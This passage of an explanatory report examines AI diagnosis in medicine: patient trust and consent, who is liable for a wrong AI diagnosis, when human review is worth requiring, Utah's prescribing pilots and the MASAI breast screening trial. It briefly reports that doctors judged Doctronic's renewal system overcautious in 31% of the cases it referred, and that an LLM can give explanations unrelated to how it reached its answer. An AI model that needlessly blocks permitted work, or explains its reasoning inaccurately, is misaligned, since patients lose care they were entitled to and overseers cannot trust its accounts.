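Experience with chatbots seems to increase people's confidence in their own judgement. In KFF's second poll, 56% of adults were confident that they could tell whether health information from a chatbot was true. The share was 69% among people who used AI for health at least monthly and 51% among the rest. The poll did not test whether the confident people judged more accurately. Brodeur and colleagues, who ran the study of Google's AMIE in a Boston clinic, concluded from earlier research that nobody should count on patients to oversee an AI system.

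### Attitudes after using AMIE

Trust in AI is also much higher among people who use it. In KFF's first poll, 69% of those who had used AI for physical health advice trusted it to give reliable health information, compared with 18% of those who had not. People who already trust AI are more likely to try it, so this gap doesn't show that using it increases trust.

The AMIE study is better evidence because it surveyed the same patients several times. Their attitudes towards AI improved after the chat and remained more positive after they had seen their doctor. In interviews, some said they had been sceptical at first, and many called AMIE empathetic and easy to understand. Most patients would have been happy to use it again, even though fewer than half thought it seemed honest and trustworthy, or that it would keep their information confidential.

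These patients were not typical, however. They were younger than the clinic's usual patients, and only 140 eligible patients agreed to take part, although the clinic had 1,452 urgent appointments during the study. The researchers offered each patient $25, then raised this to $50 because recruitment was slow.

The conditions were also reassuring, because patients knew that a doctor was watching and that they would soon see another. The watching doctor talked to them before they filled in the second questionnaire, so some of the improvement may be due to that conversation. The study shows that people can come to like an AI system that prepares them for an appointment, but not how they would feel about one that replaced the appointment.

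### What comfort is a reason for

A patient's discomfort with AI is a reason to offer that patient an alternative. People can refuse a treatment that would save their life without having to prove that their reasons are good, and people who want AI deserve the same respect. Three per cent of American adults is about 8 million people, and if a system is safe, other people's unease is a poor reason to keep it from them. Health services can use surveys to estimate how many patients will want a human, but they shouldn't use them to decide whether the rest may use AI.

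Comfort also affects whether patients benefit from a diagnosis, because they may not follow advice they don't trust. Suppose 1,000 people need treatment, and a doctor would diagnose 900 of them correctly and an AI system 950. If 80% of patients follow the doctor's advice and 75% follow the AI's, 720 get the right treatment from the doctor and about 712 from the AI, even though the AI is more accurate.

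Uneasy patients may also withhold facts, though some are more open with a machine. Kikuchi and colleagues found that 18% of adults use chatbots to get health information they are uncomfortable talking about. In the Zocdoc survey, about a fifth of patients tried to hide their use of AI from their doctors, mostly because they feared the doctor's reaction. But 77% of adults in KFF's first poll were worried about the privacy of medical information they give to AI tools. A man who drinks heavily might admit it to a chatbot at home but not to one whose notes go to his doctor and insurer. People may therefore be less frank with an AI that makes official diagnoses than with a private chatbot.

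How comfortable patients feel with AI is not evidence about its safety. KFF found that 92% of people who had used AI for physical health advice were at least somewhat satisfied with the answers, but someone whose chatbot missed an early cancer would probably have been satisfied too. In the label experiments, people became warier of advice that had not changed. When a company applies for a licence, the regulator should therefore judge accuracy without counting the company's satisfaction scores or opponents' polls showing that the public is nervous.

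### Disclosure, refusal and a human messenger

The least demanding way to respect patients' preferences is to tell them when AI makes a diagnosis. Pew Research Center's *Americans want transparency when AI is used in their healthcare* (2026) reports that 81% of adults think a clinician or clinic should do this, and that 46% are not sure whether a clinician has ever used AI in their care. Disclosure may lead some patients to ignore correct advice, as the label experiments suggest. Concealing the AI would avoid that, but patients could not refuse it, and those who found out later would have good reason to trust their clinic less.

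Many people want a choice as well as notice. In the same survey, 63% wanted more say over whether AI is used in their care. In another poll, of 1,500 adults, 83% thought they should have the right to opt out, according to TechTarget's *Consumers turn to AI to fill in healthcare experience gaps*.

In *The right to refuse diagnostics and treatment planning by artificial intelligence* (2020), the philosophers Thomas Ploug and Søren Holm argue that patients should be able to refuse AI diagnosis for any of three reasons. They say that doctors help patients work out what they value and act on it, that AI systems can be biased and hard to understand, and that people may reasonably worry about what AI will do to health care and society.

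One objection to a right to refuse AI diagnosis is that patients don't normally choose how a hospital reaches a diagnosis. They can't insist, for example, that a technician count their blood cells by hand. But a clinician interprets the machine's blood count, whereas an autonomous AI system interprets the evidence and decides on the diagnosis itself. The argument about values is stronger for treatment than for diagnosis, as it was for the two men with the same prostate cancer. The right to refuse AI diagnosis therefore rests mainly on the other two reasons and on the general principle that patients must consent to what is done to them.

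| Arrangement | What the patient gets | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Notice that AI is making the diagnosis | There may be no alternative |
| Right to refuse beforehand | A clinician's diagnosis instead | The clinician may be slower, dearer or less accurate |
| Right to ask for a human afterwards | A clinician who looks at the case again | The patients who ask may not be the ones with a wrong diagnosis |
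| Human messenger | Someone who explains the AI's result and answers questions | Patients may assume that this person has checked it |

A right to ask for human review after an AI diagnosis is a weak safety measure. Patients can't easily tell good advice from bad, so a person with a wrong but reassuring diagnosis has no reason to ask. The right mostly helps people who are worried or who know that the AI had a fact wrong.

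The cheapest way to keep a person involved is to have someone deliver the AI's diagnosis. A nurse could phone a woman with a bladder infection, tell her what the AI has concluded, explain the antibiotic and ask whether anything has changed. If the woman mentioned a new fever, the nurse would pass the case to a doctor. The nurse would not make her own diagnosis, so she could not replace a correct one with a wrong one, as a doctor who can overrule the AI might. The call might ease the fear of being treated as an average case, but none of the experiments above tested this. The nurse would also have to say plainly that she has not checked the diagnosis, so that patients are not comforted by a false belief that she has.

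### Who pays for the human option

A right to a human doctor costs money if many people use it. Suppose 1,000 patients a week come to an AI service, and a doctor's visit takes 18 minutes, as it did in the Cedars-Sinai study. If 10% ask for a doctor, the service needs 30 hours of a doctor's time a week. If 41% ask, the share who told Pew they were not open to AI diagnosis, it needs 123 hours, or about three full-time doctors. Real demand would probably fall between these figures, because people who reject AI in a survey may accept it when it is faster.

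If patients have to pay extra to see a doctor, only those with money can refuse AI. This would be especially unfair because poorer people are the most reluctant to accept it. In Pew Research Center's *Appendix* (2026), 43% of upper-income adults were comfortable with their doctor using AI for diagnosis and treatment, compared with 22% of lower-income adults. If the company has to pay for the doctor instead, it will spread the cost over all its patients, and it has a reason to make that option hard to find. A regulator could discourage companies from hiding it by publishing how many patients ask for a doctor and how long they wait.

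Where a clinic replaces doctors with AI, it seems fair that patients who refuse the AI should pay nothing extra to see a doctor, because the clinic is taking away something they had. It is harder to say what patients are owed where there was no doctor before. If they refuse the AI, they go without unless somebody provides an alternative. Brown and Yamoah describe chatbots in Ghana that ask people about their symptoms by phone and tell them how serious the problem is or where to go. For some users, this may be the only advice they get before deciding whether to seek care.

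If a law required a doctor to be available immediately, AI diagnostic services might close in the places with the fewest doctors, and patients who would have accepted the AI would lose it. For problems that can wait, it would be more realistic to require a remote clinician to call back within a day or two. The service should tell patients that they are choosing between AI now and a doctor later, and give them an honest estimate of the wait. Patients who agreed to use the AI would then be making a real choice, though between two limited options. The state would still have a duty to find them a doctor, and an inaccurate system would still be unacceptable even if they had nowhere else to go.

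## Who answers for a wrong AI diagnosis

Patients who agree to an AI diagnosis do not give up their right to compensation if it is wrong. Whom they can claim against depends largely on what a human did in their case. Suppose a retired teacher has a chest X-ray for a cough. An AI system rates it as normal, although it shows a small shadow on her lung. A year later she learns that the shadow was cancer and has spread.

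American law offers her three main kinds of claim, with details that differ between states:

- Malpractice is negligence by a professional. She must prove that a doctor owed her care, fell below the standard of a reasonably careful colleague, and harmed her as a result.
- Product liability applies to the maker of a defective product. She must prove the defect and the harm it caused.
- Institutional negligence applies to a hospital or clinic that chose, staffed or supervised a service carelessly. She must prove the carelessness and the harm it caused.

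Courts have had little chance to apply these rules to AI. Healthcare Brew (2025) reported in April 2025 that there had been no notable malpractice suits over AI.

Proving harm is difficult in any cancer case, because the patient was already ill. Suppose prompt treatment would have given the teacher a 40% chance of survival and she now has 10%. Under the traditional rule she would lose her case, because she would probably have died even with prompt treatment. Some states instead compensate patients for the lost chance, which would give her about 30% of the damages for a death.

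### A doctor who accepted the AI's advice

If a radiologist looked at the X-ray and agreed with the AI's result, the teacher's main claim is for malpractice against the radiologist. *Ethical and Legal Challenges of Partially and Fully Autonomous AI in Healthcare* (Iong, 2026) reports that most legal experts regard AI as a tool in this situation and the doctor as responsible for the decision. The teacher doesn't have to explain how the software works, because other radiologists can look at the same X-ray and tell the court whether a careful radiologist would have seen the shadow. If the hospital employs the radiologist, the teacher can usually claim against the hospital too, because employers answer for their employees' negligence.

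Lawsuits against the software company are harder to win. AJMC's *FAQs About AI in Radiology* (2026) describes American vendors' exposure to liability as limited and uneven. The company can reply that its software only gave advice, which a doctor was supposed to check. Courts have also not settled whether software by itself counts as a product.

The law could eventually also penalise doctors for not using AI. Iong notes an emerging argument that a doctor who ignores an accurate, widely used tool may fall below the standard of care. A radiologist who read the teacher's X-ray without AI and missed the shadow might then have to explain why they hadn't used the software.

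### A doctor who signs hundreds of reports a day

If the hospital has the AI write every report and one radiologist approves 300 in an eight-hour day, the radiologist has 96 seconds for each. The teacher can still sue the radiologist for malpractice, since being too busy to look properly is no defence against a patient's claim.

She may have a better claim against the hospital, which set the number. She would have to prove that the hospital knew, or should have known, that nobody could check X-rays properly at that speed, and that a proper check would have found her cancer. The hospital could cite the experiments on reviewers and argue that, if even careful reviewers catch fewer than half of an AI system's mistakes, a slower check would probably have missed the shadow too. Her best answer would be to have several radiologists read the X-ray without knowing what happened to her. If they easily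 saw the shadow, the general catch rate would be much less relevant.

If the AI is wrong in 1% of cases and the radiologist catches 40% of its mistakes, nearly two wrong reports a day go out under the radiologist's name, or about 400 over 220 working days. Most will do little harm, but any of them could lead to a lawsuit.

The anthropologist Madeleine Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, despite having had little control over it. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, this person protects the system and the company behind it. *Doctors, Bots And The Buck* (Phillips, 2026) reports that Medical Protection, an organisation that defends doctors against claims, uses the term "liability sink" for much the same thing. KevinMD (2026) describes how this happens with AI-written medical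 notes, where the vendor disclaims responsibility and the clinician reviews and signs the notes.

The comparison fits a junior doctor who can't change the quota better than a senior radiologist who is well paid to sign reports and could refuse to sign so many. Removing the doctor's liability altogether would also remove a strong reason to object to the quota. It makes more sense to hold the hospital liable as well as the doctor, and California seems to be moving this way. Under its new laws, hospitals and clinics, as well as developers, will answer for how AI behaves in patient care, according to Pitts and Hennessy (2026) in *What To Expect From Calif.'s Incoming Health AI Laws*.

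### How jurors judge a doctor who disagreed with AI

Jurors may treat the same missed diagnosis differently depending on what the AI found. In 2025, Bernstein and colleagues asked people to judge a radiologist sued for missing a brain bleed or a lung cancer. According to AJMC, a radiologist tends to look more liable after disagreeing with an AI that correctly detected the disease. Jurors may be more forgiving when the AI is prone to false alarms or to missing disease.

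It is reasonable to expect more of a doctor who received a warning. But jurors in a real trial would see only the warning that turned out to be right. When a disease is rare, a fairly accurate classifier can raise eleven false alarms for every true one, and a doctor who has correctly dismissed eleven may dismiss the twelfth too. A court should hear how often the system's warnings are wrong before it judges the doctor. The cases were also imagined, and a real jury would hear days of evidence and discuss it.

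If doctors expect juries to behave this way, agreeing with the AI becomes safer for them, even when they doubt it. Medical Economics' *Are physicians at fault for AI errors?* reports that a policy brief in JAMA Health Forum called the doctor's position "no-win" because doctors have to rely on tools whose workings they can't see and remain fully accountable for the result.

The AMA's policy of 9 November 2026 responds to this pressure. NewsBreak reports that the AMA will seek laws protecting doctors from liability for choosing not to use an AI tool or for rejecting its advice. This would let a radiologist dismiss a doubtful warning without fear of a lawsuit. But if the AI had flagged the teacher's shadow and the radiologist had carelessly dismissed it, a broad version of the law could leave the teacher unable to sue the radiologist. A narrower law could protect only doctors who had a reasonable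 ground for disagreeing and wrote it down.

### An AI system with no doctor on the case

If the AI cleared the X-ray by itself, as some European systems may, no doctor made a decision that the teacher could call malpractice. She also can't sue the software, because it is not a legal person. Some legal scholars have proposed making it one, with its own insurance or compensation fund, but Iong says no jurisdiction has fully done so. Critics think legal personhood would let the people behind the system escape responsibility.

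Her main claim is therefore against the maker, for a defective product. A wrong result isn't enough to prove a defect, because a system that is promised to catch 99% of abnormal X-rays still misses one in 100 when it works as promised. She would also have to show, for instance, that the system performed worse than the company claimed, that a safer design was feasible, or that the company failed to warn hospitals about a known weakness. The company holds most of this evidence. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI liability* argues that courts can't work out what caused the harm unless someone can reconstruct which version of the model ran, what it reported and how uncertain it was.

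She could also sue the hospital, which may have used the software on patients outside its intended scope or never tested it on the hospital's own X-rays. The Epic Sepsis Model shows why local testing matters. Cognizant's *Who is accountable when clinical AI gets it wrong?* (2026) reports that the model missed 67% of patients with sepsis in an outside evaluation and had no FDA clearance, so hospitals were the main check on it. Some legal scholars would go further and hold hospitals liable for autonomous AI as they are for their staff, even if they chose and tested the system carefully. Patients could then claim against a party able to pay, but Iong warns that hospitals might avoid useful systems for fear of liability.

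| Who decided | The teacher's main claim | What she must prove | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| A doctor who agreed with the AI | Malpractice by the doctor | A careful radiologist would have seen the shadow | Showing that a year's delay changed the outcome |
| A doctor signing 300 reports a day | Malpractice, and negligence by the hospital | The workload made a proper check impossible, and a proper check would have found the cancer | Reviewers often miss AI mistakes even when they have time |
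| AI alone | Product liability, and negligence by the hospital | The software was defective, or the hospital chose, tested or used it carelessly | A miss is not necessarily a defect, and the company holds the evidence |

The Cicero Institute's model act would give her a simpler claim against a licensed AI company. When a patient reasonably relies on the company's service, the act creates a relationship like the one between doctor and patient, with the same kind of civil liability. She could then argue that a reasonably prudent radiologist would have seen the shadow, and she would not have to show what was wrong with the software.

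This standard can be hard on the maker of a good system. Suppose radiologists would miss 20 of 100 cancers and an AI system misses 10, including six that a careful radiologist would have seen. The company would face six strong claims and get no credit for the 16 cancers its system found that radiologists would have missed. The standard is still fair to the six patients, who would have been better off with a radiologist. If the system really is safer overall, the company should be able to spread the cost of compensating them over everyone it serves.

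### Who should pay

The AMA's policy asks makers of autonomous diagnostic systems to accept liability and carry insurance for it. Digital Diagnostics, which sells an autonomous eye exam, carries malpractice insurance for the exam. Insurance makes it more likely that a patient with a valid claim gets paid, and it gives the insurer a reason to study the system's mistakes before setting a premium. But insurers have few past claims against autonomous AI to work from, so early premiums may not accurately reflect how safe a system is.

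On October 29, 2026, the AMA published a brief on how to divide liability among several parties. As quoted in Nonalgorithmic, it assigns responsibility by "each party's authority, access to information, and ability to prevent or mitigate harm". Developers answer for what they design and build, health systems for where and how they use it, and doctors for the judgement they can meaningfully exercise. In the teacher's case, the radiologist would bear most of the blame if there was time to study the X-ray, but much of it would shift to the hospital if it demanded 300 signatures a day. If no doctor was involved, the developer and the hospital would share the blame.

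According to Medical Economics, an AMA lawyer said in 2025 that the prevailing view still held doctors responsible for the results of any AI they used, but that whoever is best placed to manage the risk should carry the liability. That test fits the moral crumple zone well because it depends on what each person could actually have done. It also moves liability away from the doctors the AMA represents, though that alone does not make it wrong.

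Bruce (2026), in *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients*, reports that the brief also criticises vendors' indemnification clauses, in which one party agrees to cover another's losses. A hospital that had signed one in the vendor's favour might have to repay the vendor for damages a court had awarded because of faulty software. The teacher would get the same money, but the vendor would have less reason to fix the fault.

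Neither the brief nor the November policy is law. On November 12, two weeks after the brief, the AMA and the Federation of State Medical Boards released a report from a joint forum on accountability, *AI and the Practice of Medicine*. It sets out priorities for modernising oversight, addressing liability and preparing the workforce, according to *AMA and FSMB Release Proceedings on Accountability and Responsibility for AI* (2026). The federation's involvement matters because its members can discipline doctors and the AMA cannot. KFF reports that some incoming Democrats in Congress have said they will pursue laws on when technology companies are liable for harmful AI outputs.

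### Insurance and damages caps in the Cicero act

The Cicero Institute's proposed act would require a licensed company to carry malpractice insurance comparable to that of human specialists, taking account of how many patients it sees. Its example is $1 million for each claim and $3 million in total. That may be enough for one doctor, but an AI system can repeat a mistake in every clinic that uses it. If 30 patients each had a valid claim for $1 million, $3 million of insurance would pay them $100,000 each, and the company would owe the rest. The act would also require a bond for uninsured claims, but the minimum is only $50,000.

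It would also require companies to keep insurance cover for old mistakes for as long as state law allows malpractice claims, plus one year. This would help cancer patients in particular, because a missed tumour may take years to become apparent, and by then a start-up may have closed.

The act also caps non-economic damages while a company holds a provisional licence. These damages compensate for pain, distress and similar losses, not medical bills or lost earnings. The cap applies only if the company substantially complies with the act and its consent rules, and it does not apply to gross negligence, reckless disregard or wilful misconduct.

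The act leaves each state to set the cap. Suppose a state set it at $250,000, and the teacher had $80,000 in medical costs and a $1 million claim for suffering. She would get $330,000 instead of $1.08 million. A 45-year-old banker with the same cancer could also recover years of lost salary in full. The cap therefore takes the largest share of compensation from people with little or no income to lose, including children and many older patients.

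Cicero wants the cap to encourage companies to enter the market. Many states already cap such damages in suits against doctors, so the change may make little difference there. Elsewhere, it would reduce compensation while the state knows least about the system's safety. Patients of a fully autonomous service must at least be warned of the limit before they agree to treatment.

### Europe's new rules for defective software

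The European Union's new Product Liability Directive explicitly treats software as a product. It applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, and member states have until that date to write it into national law. Systems already on the market by then stay under the 1985 rules. Cognizant says companies that build AI into medical devices, patient apps or support programmes count as manufacturers under the new directive.

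If the teacher lived in France and a new AI system had cleared her X-ray, she would have to prove a defect, her injury and the link between them, but not that the system's maker was careless. The directive makes this easier by letting a court order the company to disclose evidence and presume a defect if it refuses. The court can also presume a defect or the link to her injury if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and she shows that the defect or link is likely. Makers remain liable for defects they introduce through later updates, which matters for software that changes every few months. But even a good system misses some cancers, so a missed cancer alone may not prove a defect.

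A hospital's careless use of a sound product still falls under national law rather than the directive. The EU has withdrawn the proposed AI Liability Directive, which would have made claims over AI easier to prove. In England and Wales, courts have held that software is not a "product" under the Consumer Protection Act 1987, according to Phillips. A patient there would normally have to prove negligence unless the software came inside a physical product, though the Law Commission plans to review the law. In a World Health Organization survey released in November 2025, only four countries in the European region reported having liability standards for AI errors, according to Becker's Hospital Review.

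### Compensation and accountability

An insured company could pay the teacher in full without anyone telling her why the system missed her cancer. The money would make up for some of her loss, but accountability requires someone to explain the decision and face consequences for it. Critics of autonomous AI think this has to be a person.

Azra Bihorac, the doctor who writes Nonalgorithmic, asks of any AI licensing bill whom the patient can name as responsible. Under the Cicero act, that would be a company. The act requires fully autonomous services to have a medical director, a licensed doctor who oversees safety and the handover of difficult cases, but the role does not by itself make that doctor liable for the AI's decisions. Bihorac objects that this shields the only doctor involved from liability.

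Supporters can reply that regulators have strong powers over companies too. Under the Cicero act, the state can fine a company, restrict its service, or suspend or revoke its licence, and falling performance is reason enough for suspension. Correcting an AI system that overlooks small shadows could protect patients in every hospital that uses it, while disciplining a radiologist protects only that radiologist's future patients. The company can also test the correction on thousands of old X-rays before releasing it, whereas nobody can check in advance whether a reprimanded doctor will read more carefully.

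A doctor's explanation may be less reliable than it sounds. A radiologist asked about an X-ray from a year ago will probably not remember it, and may sincerely give a reason that played no part in the original diagnosis. An LLM can likewise produce a plausible explanation that does not reflect how it reached its answer. A record of the input, the software version and the system's past mistakes may be more informative than either explanation.

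Revoking an AI system's licence is a much bigger step than revoking a doctor's. If the system is the only source of care in several counties, a regulator may hesitate to shut it down even when it should. A company can also treat fines as a business expense, while losing a licence can end a doctor's career.

A state could answer much of the critics' objection by making one named doctor at the company personally responsible for investigating serious mistakes, explaining them to patients and suspending the system when necessary. A medical board could discipline that doctor for ignoring a pattern of missed cancers, but not for a single miss that nobody could have foreseen. The law would have to let the doctor switch the system off without the company's permission to avoid creating another moral crumple zone.

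## How to decide where human review is required

The rules on which AI diagnoses a doctor must check before they take effect should vary across medicine. If doctors reviewed no AI decisions about chest pain, some people would die at home of heart attacks that a doctor would have recognised. Reviewing every decision about mild acne, however, would waste time that other patients need. In *Balancing Innovation and Control*, Bignami, Russo and colleagues (2025) suggest guidelines for European health care in which human oversight is proportionate to the harm a patient could suffer. Harm matters most, but a health service needs to know four other things about a task before deciding whether to require review.

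| Question | How to find out |
|---|---|
| How bad is an error, and can anyone undo it? | Ask clinicians and patients to rate the possible errors |
| How often is the AI wrong? | Follow patients until the right diagnosis is clear |
| Would a reviewer notice? | Mix cases with known answers into the reviewer's normal work |
| What does waiting for a reviewer cost? | Time the reviews, and record what happens to patients in the queue |
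| Does the AI know when it is unsure? | Compare its error rate on cases where it is confident and cases where it is not |

Whether an error can be undone affects when a doctor should review an AI system's decision, as well as how much review is needed. If the system prescribes the wrong acne cream, a doctor who notices a week later can change it, so checking afterwards works nearly as well as checking beforehand. But if it sends home someone who is having a heart attack, a review a week later is too late to prevent the harm.

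### Weighing the harm of each mistake

The earlier arithmetic counted every mistake equally. To include harm, multiply each kind of mistake by how bad it is. Requiring a doctor to review every case is worthwhile when

(*e* × *c* × *A*) − ((1 − *e*) × *o* × *D*) > *k*

As before, *e* is the AI's error rate, *c* is the share of its errors that the doctor corrects, and *o* is the share of its correct decisions that the doctor overrides. *A* is the average harm of an AI error, *D* is the average harm of overriding a correct decision, and *k* is the harm per case from the delay and the use of the doctor's time. All three must use the same unit. In these invented examples, one unit is the harm of using the wrong acne cream for a few weeks. The AI is wrong in 4% of cases, and the doctor corrects 60% of its errors and overrides 1% of its correct decisions.

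| | Chest pain | Mild acne |
|---|---|---|
| Harm of an AI error | 100 | 1 |
| Harm of a wrong override | 20 | 0.5 |
| Harm that review prevents, per case | 2.4 | 0.024 |
| Harm that review adds, per case | 0.19 | 0.005 |
| Net benefit of review | about 2.2 | about 0.02 |
| Cost of delay and staff time | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Decision | Review every case | Audit a sample |

In both examples, review cuts mistakes from 40 to about 26 per 1,000 cases. For acne, this reduction isn't worth the doctor's time.

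Neither decision depends on exact numbers. An acne error would have to be about 21 times as harmful for review to be worthwhile. For chest pain, review would still be worthwhile even if the doctor corrected only 20% of the AI's errors. It would stop being worthwhile if the AI's error rate fell below about 1.2% and the doctor's behaviour stayed the same. People who disagree about the inputs can therefore check whether their disagreement would change the decision before trying to resolve it.

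If patients with chest pain had to wait an hour for a reviewer, the delay could easily do more harm than the 2.2 units that review prevents. The AI could instead send people to the emergency department immediately, with a doctor reviewing only its decisions to keep someone at home. This would avoid holding up ambulances for approval and prevent reviewers from wrongly cancelling them.

### What the formula leaves out

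Using the average harm per error can overstate the benefit of review if doctors mostly catch the less harmful errors. Suppose a quarter of the AI's errors on chest pain are missed heart attacks, each with a harm of 400, and the rest are almost harmless. The average harm is still 100. A doctor who corrects 80% of the almost harmless errors and none of the missed heart attacks corrects 60% of errors overall. By the formula, this doctor's review prevents 2.4 units of harm per case, but it actually prevents almost none.

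A health service should therefore do this calculation separately for the most dangerous errors. *From Black-Box Confidence to Measurable Trust in Clinical AI* (Zabolotnii, Holinko and Antonenko, 2026) warns that a system with acceptable average quality can still be dangerous if its worst errors fall in high-risk cases. It recommends extra checks on findings where a mistake would do the most damage, instead of equal checks on everything. The service should also do the calculation separately for different groups of patients. If the AI is wrong three times as often about people who speak through an interpreter, review may be worthwhile for them but not for others.

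The formula also compares AI with review to AI without it, so it can't be used to decide whether to use the AI at all. In the chest pain example, review still leaves 16 of the AI's errors in every 1,000 cases and adds nearly 10 new ones. If doctors working alone would make fewer than 26 errors, or less harmful ones, the clinic should leave chest pain to them. If the patients have no doctor, the clinic should compare the AI with what happens to them now.

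Review also has benefits beyond the individual case. It produces the data a regulator needs to judge the AI, and it keeps doctors in practice so they can take over when the AI fails. These are reasons to review somewhat more cases than the formula suggests, especially when a system is new.

*A* and *D* are value judgements. Statistics can't determine how many weeks of needless worry are as bad as one missed cancer. A regulator has to choose, and should publish the numbers so that patients and doctors can object.

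### How much evidence justifies withdrawing review

When a new AI system gets through its first few hundred cases without serious harm, its developer will want to stop paying doctors to check them. But after *n* cases with no serious errors, the true rate of serious errors could still be as high as about 3/*n*, with 95% confidence. This is because, if the true rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no serious errors in *n* cases is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*.

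| Cases with no serious error | Highest plausible rate | Equivalent in Utah's trials |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | Nolla's first stage, for acne |
| 250 | 1.2% | Doctronic's first phase, for one group of drugs |
| 500 | 0.6% | Nolla's first two stages together |
| 3,000 | 0.1%, or one in 1,000 | None |

To show that the rate of serious errors is below one in 1,000, a company would need about 4,700 cases if one such error occurs, instead of 3,000 if none do.

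These figures assume that reviewers notice every serious error. If they notice only 60%, some cases counted as clean contain serious errors, and it takes about 5,000 cases to show a rate of one in 1,000. The cases must also resemble the ones the system will handle alone, and the same version of the model must have decided them all.

Under the formula, reviewing chest pain cases stopped being worthwhile once the AI's error rate fell below about 1.2%, so the evidence should show that the rate is below that level. This would take roughly 260 cases without an error, but an AI system that was wrong 1% of the time would have only a 7% chance of making no errors in that many cases. A sensible test would allow a few errors in a larger number of cases. For example, five errors in 1,000 cases would put the highest plausible error rate just above 1%.

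After doctors stop checking every case, an audit has to find any new problem. If ten patients in a month get a seriously wrong decision, an audit of 10% of cases has a 65% chance of including at least one of them, and a 5% audit has a 40% chance. If the auditor notices only 60% of the errors in the cases they review, the 10% audit's chance of finding one falls to 46%. An audit can therefore take months to reveal a problem that affects ten patients a month.

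### Utah's stages by this measure

Nolla's first stage seems long enough for acne. A rate of serious errors as high as 3% would be worrying, but a doctor still checks every case within a week during the second stage, and most mistakes with creams do little lasting damage. By the time Nolla moves to a monthly audit, 500 cases without a serious error would have put the highest plausible rate at 0.6%.

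Whether 250 renewals are enough for Doctronic's first phase depends on the drug. Even if none of them contains a serious error, the true rate of serious errors could be as high as 1.2%. That is tolerable for allergy tablets, but for a blood thinner it would mean up to 120 serious errors in 10,000 renewals, and some of those patients could bleed to death or have a stroke. A regulator could reasonably require 3,000 renewals for the most dangerous drugs and accept 250 for the safest. Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz has called the system "infinitely safer than a human doctor", according to Becker's Hospital Review. No number of cases could show that, and a few hundred are too few to show that it is even slightly safer.

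Utah has now published how often doctors agreed with Doctronic's prescription renewal system. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that in the first five months the system recommended renewal in 72% of cases and passed the other 28% to a doctor. Doctors agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals and wanted more information, such as a laboratory result, before renewing the other 9%. They judged the system overcautious in 31% of the cases it passed on.

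Doctronic would fall short of Nolla's standard of 95% agreement. But a doctor who wants another blood test disagrees less strongly than one who thinks a renewal is dangerous, and may simply be more cautious than colleagues. The agreement rate can't show whether a patient would have been harmed without the test. To find out, reviewers would have to follow these patients and record how often the missing result would have changed the prescription. The Utah Department of Commerce (2026) says the trial scores each disagreement for risk using an established academic method, which is a good start.

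The trial is less able to detect harm once doctors stop checking every case. Doctronic's agreement with the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy requires it to report any bad outcome from a renewal "of which Participant becomes aware". But a patient who has a stroke in another city may never tell the company that renewed their prescription for $4. Contacting a random sample of patients a few months later would find more of these cases than waiting for complaints.

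### Giving the riskiest cases more attention

A health service can have people spend more time on the cases where they are most likely to find something, instead of treating every case of a given kind the same way. The best evidence comes from breast screening. European programmes normally have two radiologists read every mammogram (breast X-ray). The Swedish MASAI trial (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) used an AI system to decide which mammograms needed a second reader.

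*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women at four sites to AI-supported screening or standard double reading between April 2021 and December 2022. In the AI-supported group, the AI scored each mammogram from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10, about 7% of the total. The radiologists could see the scores. For scores of 8 or more, they could also turn on marks around suspicious areas after reading the image without them. If the AI failed to score a mammogram, it received standard double reading.

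The trial's main measure was interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between a clear screening result and the next screening. They include cancers that the radiologists missed and fast-growing ones that appeared later. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, January 2026) presents these results, and Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* gives the number of interval cancers in each group.

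| | AI-supported screening | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| False alarms | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Radiologists did 44% fewer readings and found 29% more cancers, with almost the same number of false alarms. The interval cancer rate was 12% lower, with a plausible range from 35% lower to 18% higher. The researchers had decided beforehand that up to 20% higher would be acceptable, so the trial met its goal. The result is good evidence that dropping the second reader for most women was not much worse, but it doesn't establish that AI reduced interval cancers. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a position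 paper by an expert panel, notes that the reduction was not statistically significant, though it calls the trial a milestone.

The AI group had fewer interval cancers that were invasive (75 compared with 89), larger than 2 cm (38 compared with 48) or of the more aggressive types (43 compared with 59). Gommers and colleagues describe these differences but do not present them as statistically tested.

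It is also unclear how much finding the extra cancers at screening will help patients. The trial randomly assigned women to two groups of almost equal size, so both should have had about the same number of cancers. Screening found 76 more cancers in the AI group, but that group had only 11 fewer interval cancers. Without AI, most of the extra cancers would therefore probably not have been found within two years. Some of these women will benefit from earlier treatment, but others may have been treated for a cancer that would never have troubled them. Reassuringly, Hernström and colleagues found no increase in the low-grade, non-invasive cancers that are most likely to be harmless. Later screening rounds should show how many advanced cancers the early detection prevented.

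The scores were a good guide to which mammograms needed a second reader. Springer Medicine reports that in an interim analysis of the trial, radiologists found 208 of the AI group's 244 cancers in mammograms that scored 10, or about one cancer per 14 mammograms. They found about one per 1,000 in mammograms with lower scores. A second reader who looked only at the mammograms that scored 10 would spend far less time on healthy women.

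The radiologists' judgement still mattered. They had instructions to recall women whose mammograms were in the top 1% for risk, unless the finding was obviously a false alarm, and they recalled only 38.9% of those women. If the programme had recalled every woman with a score of 10, it would have recalled about 3,800 women instead of 1,110.

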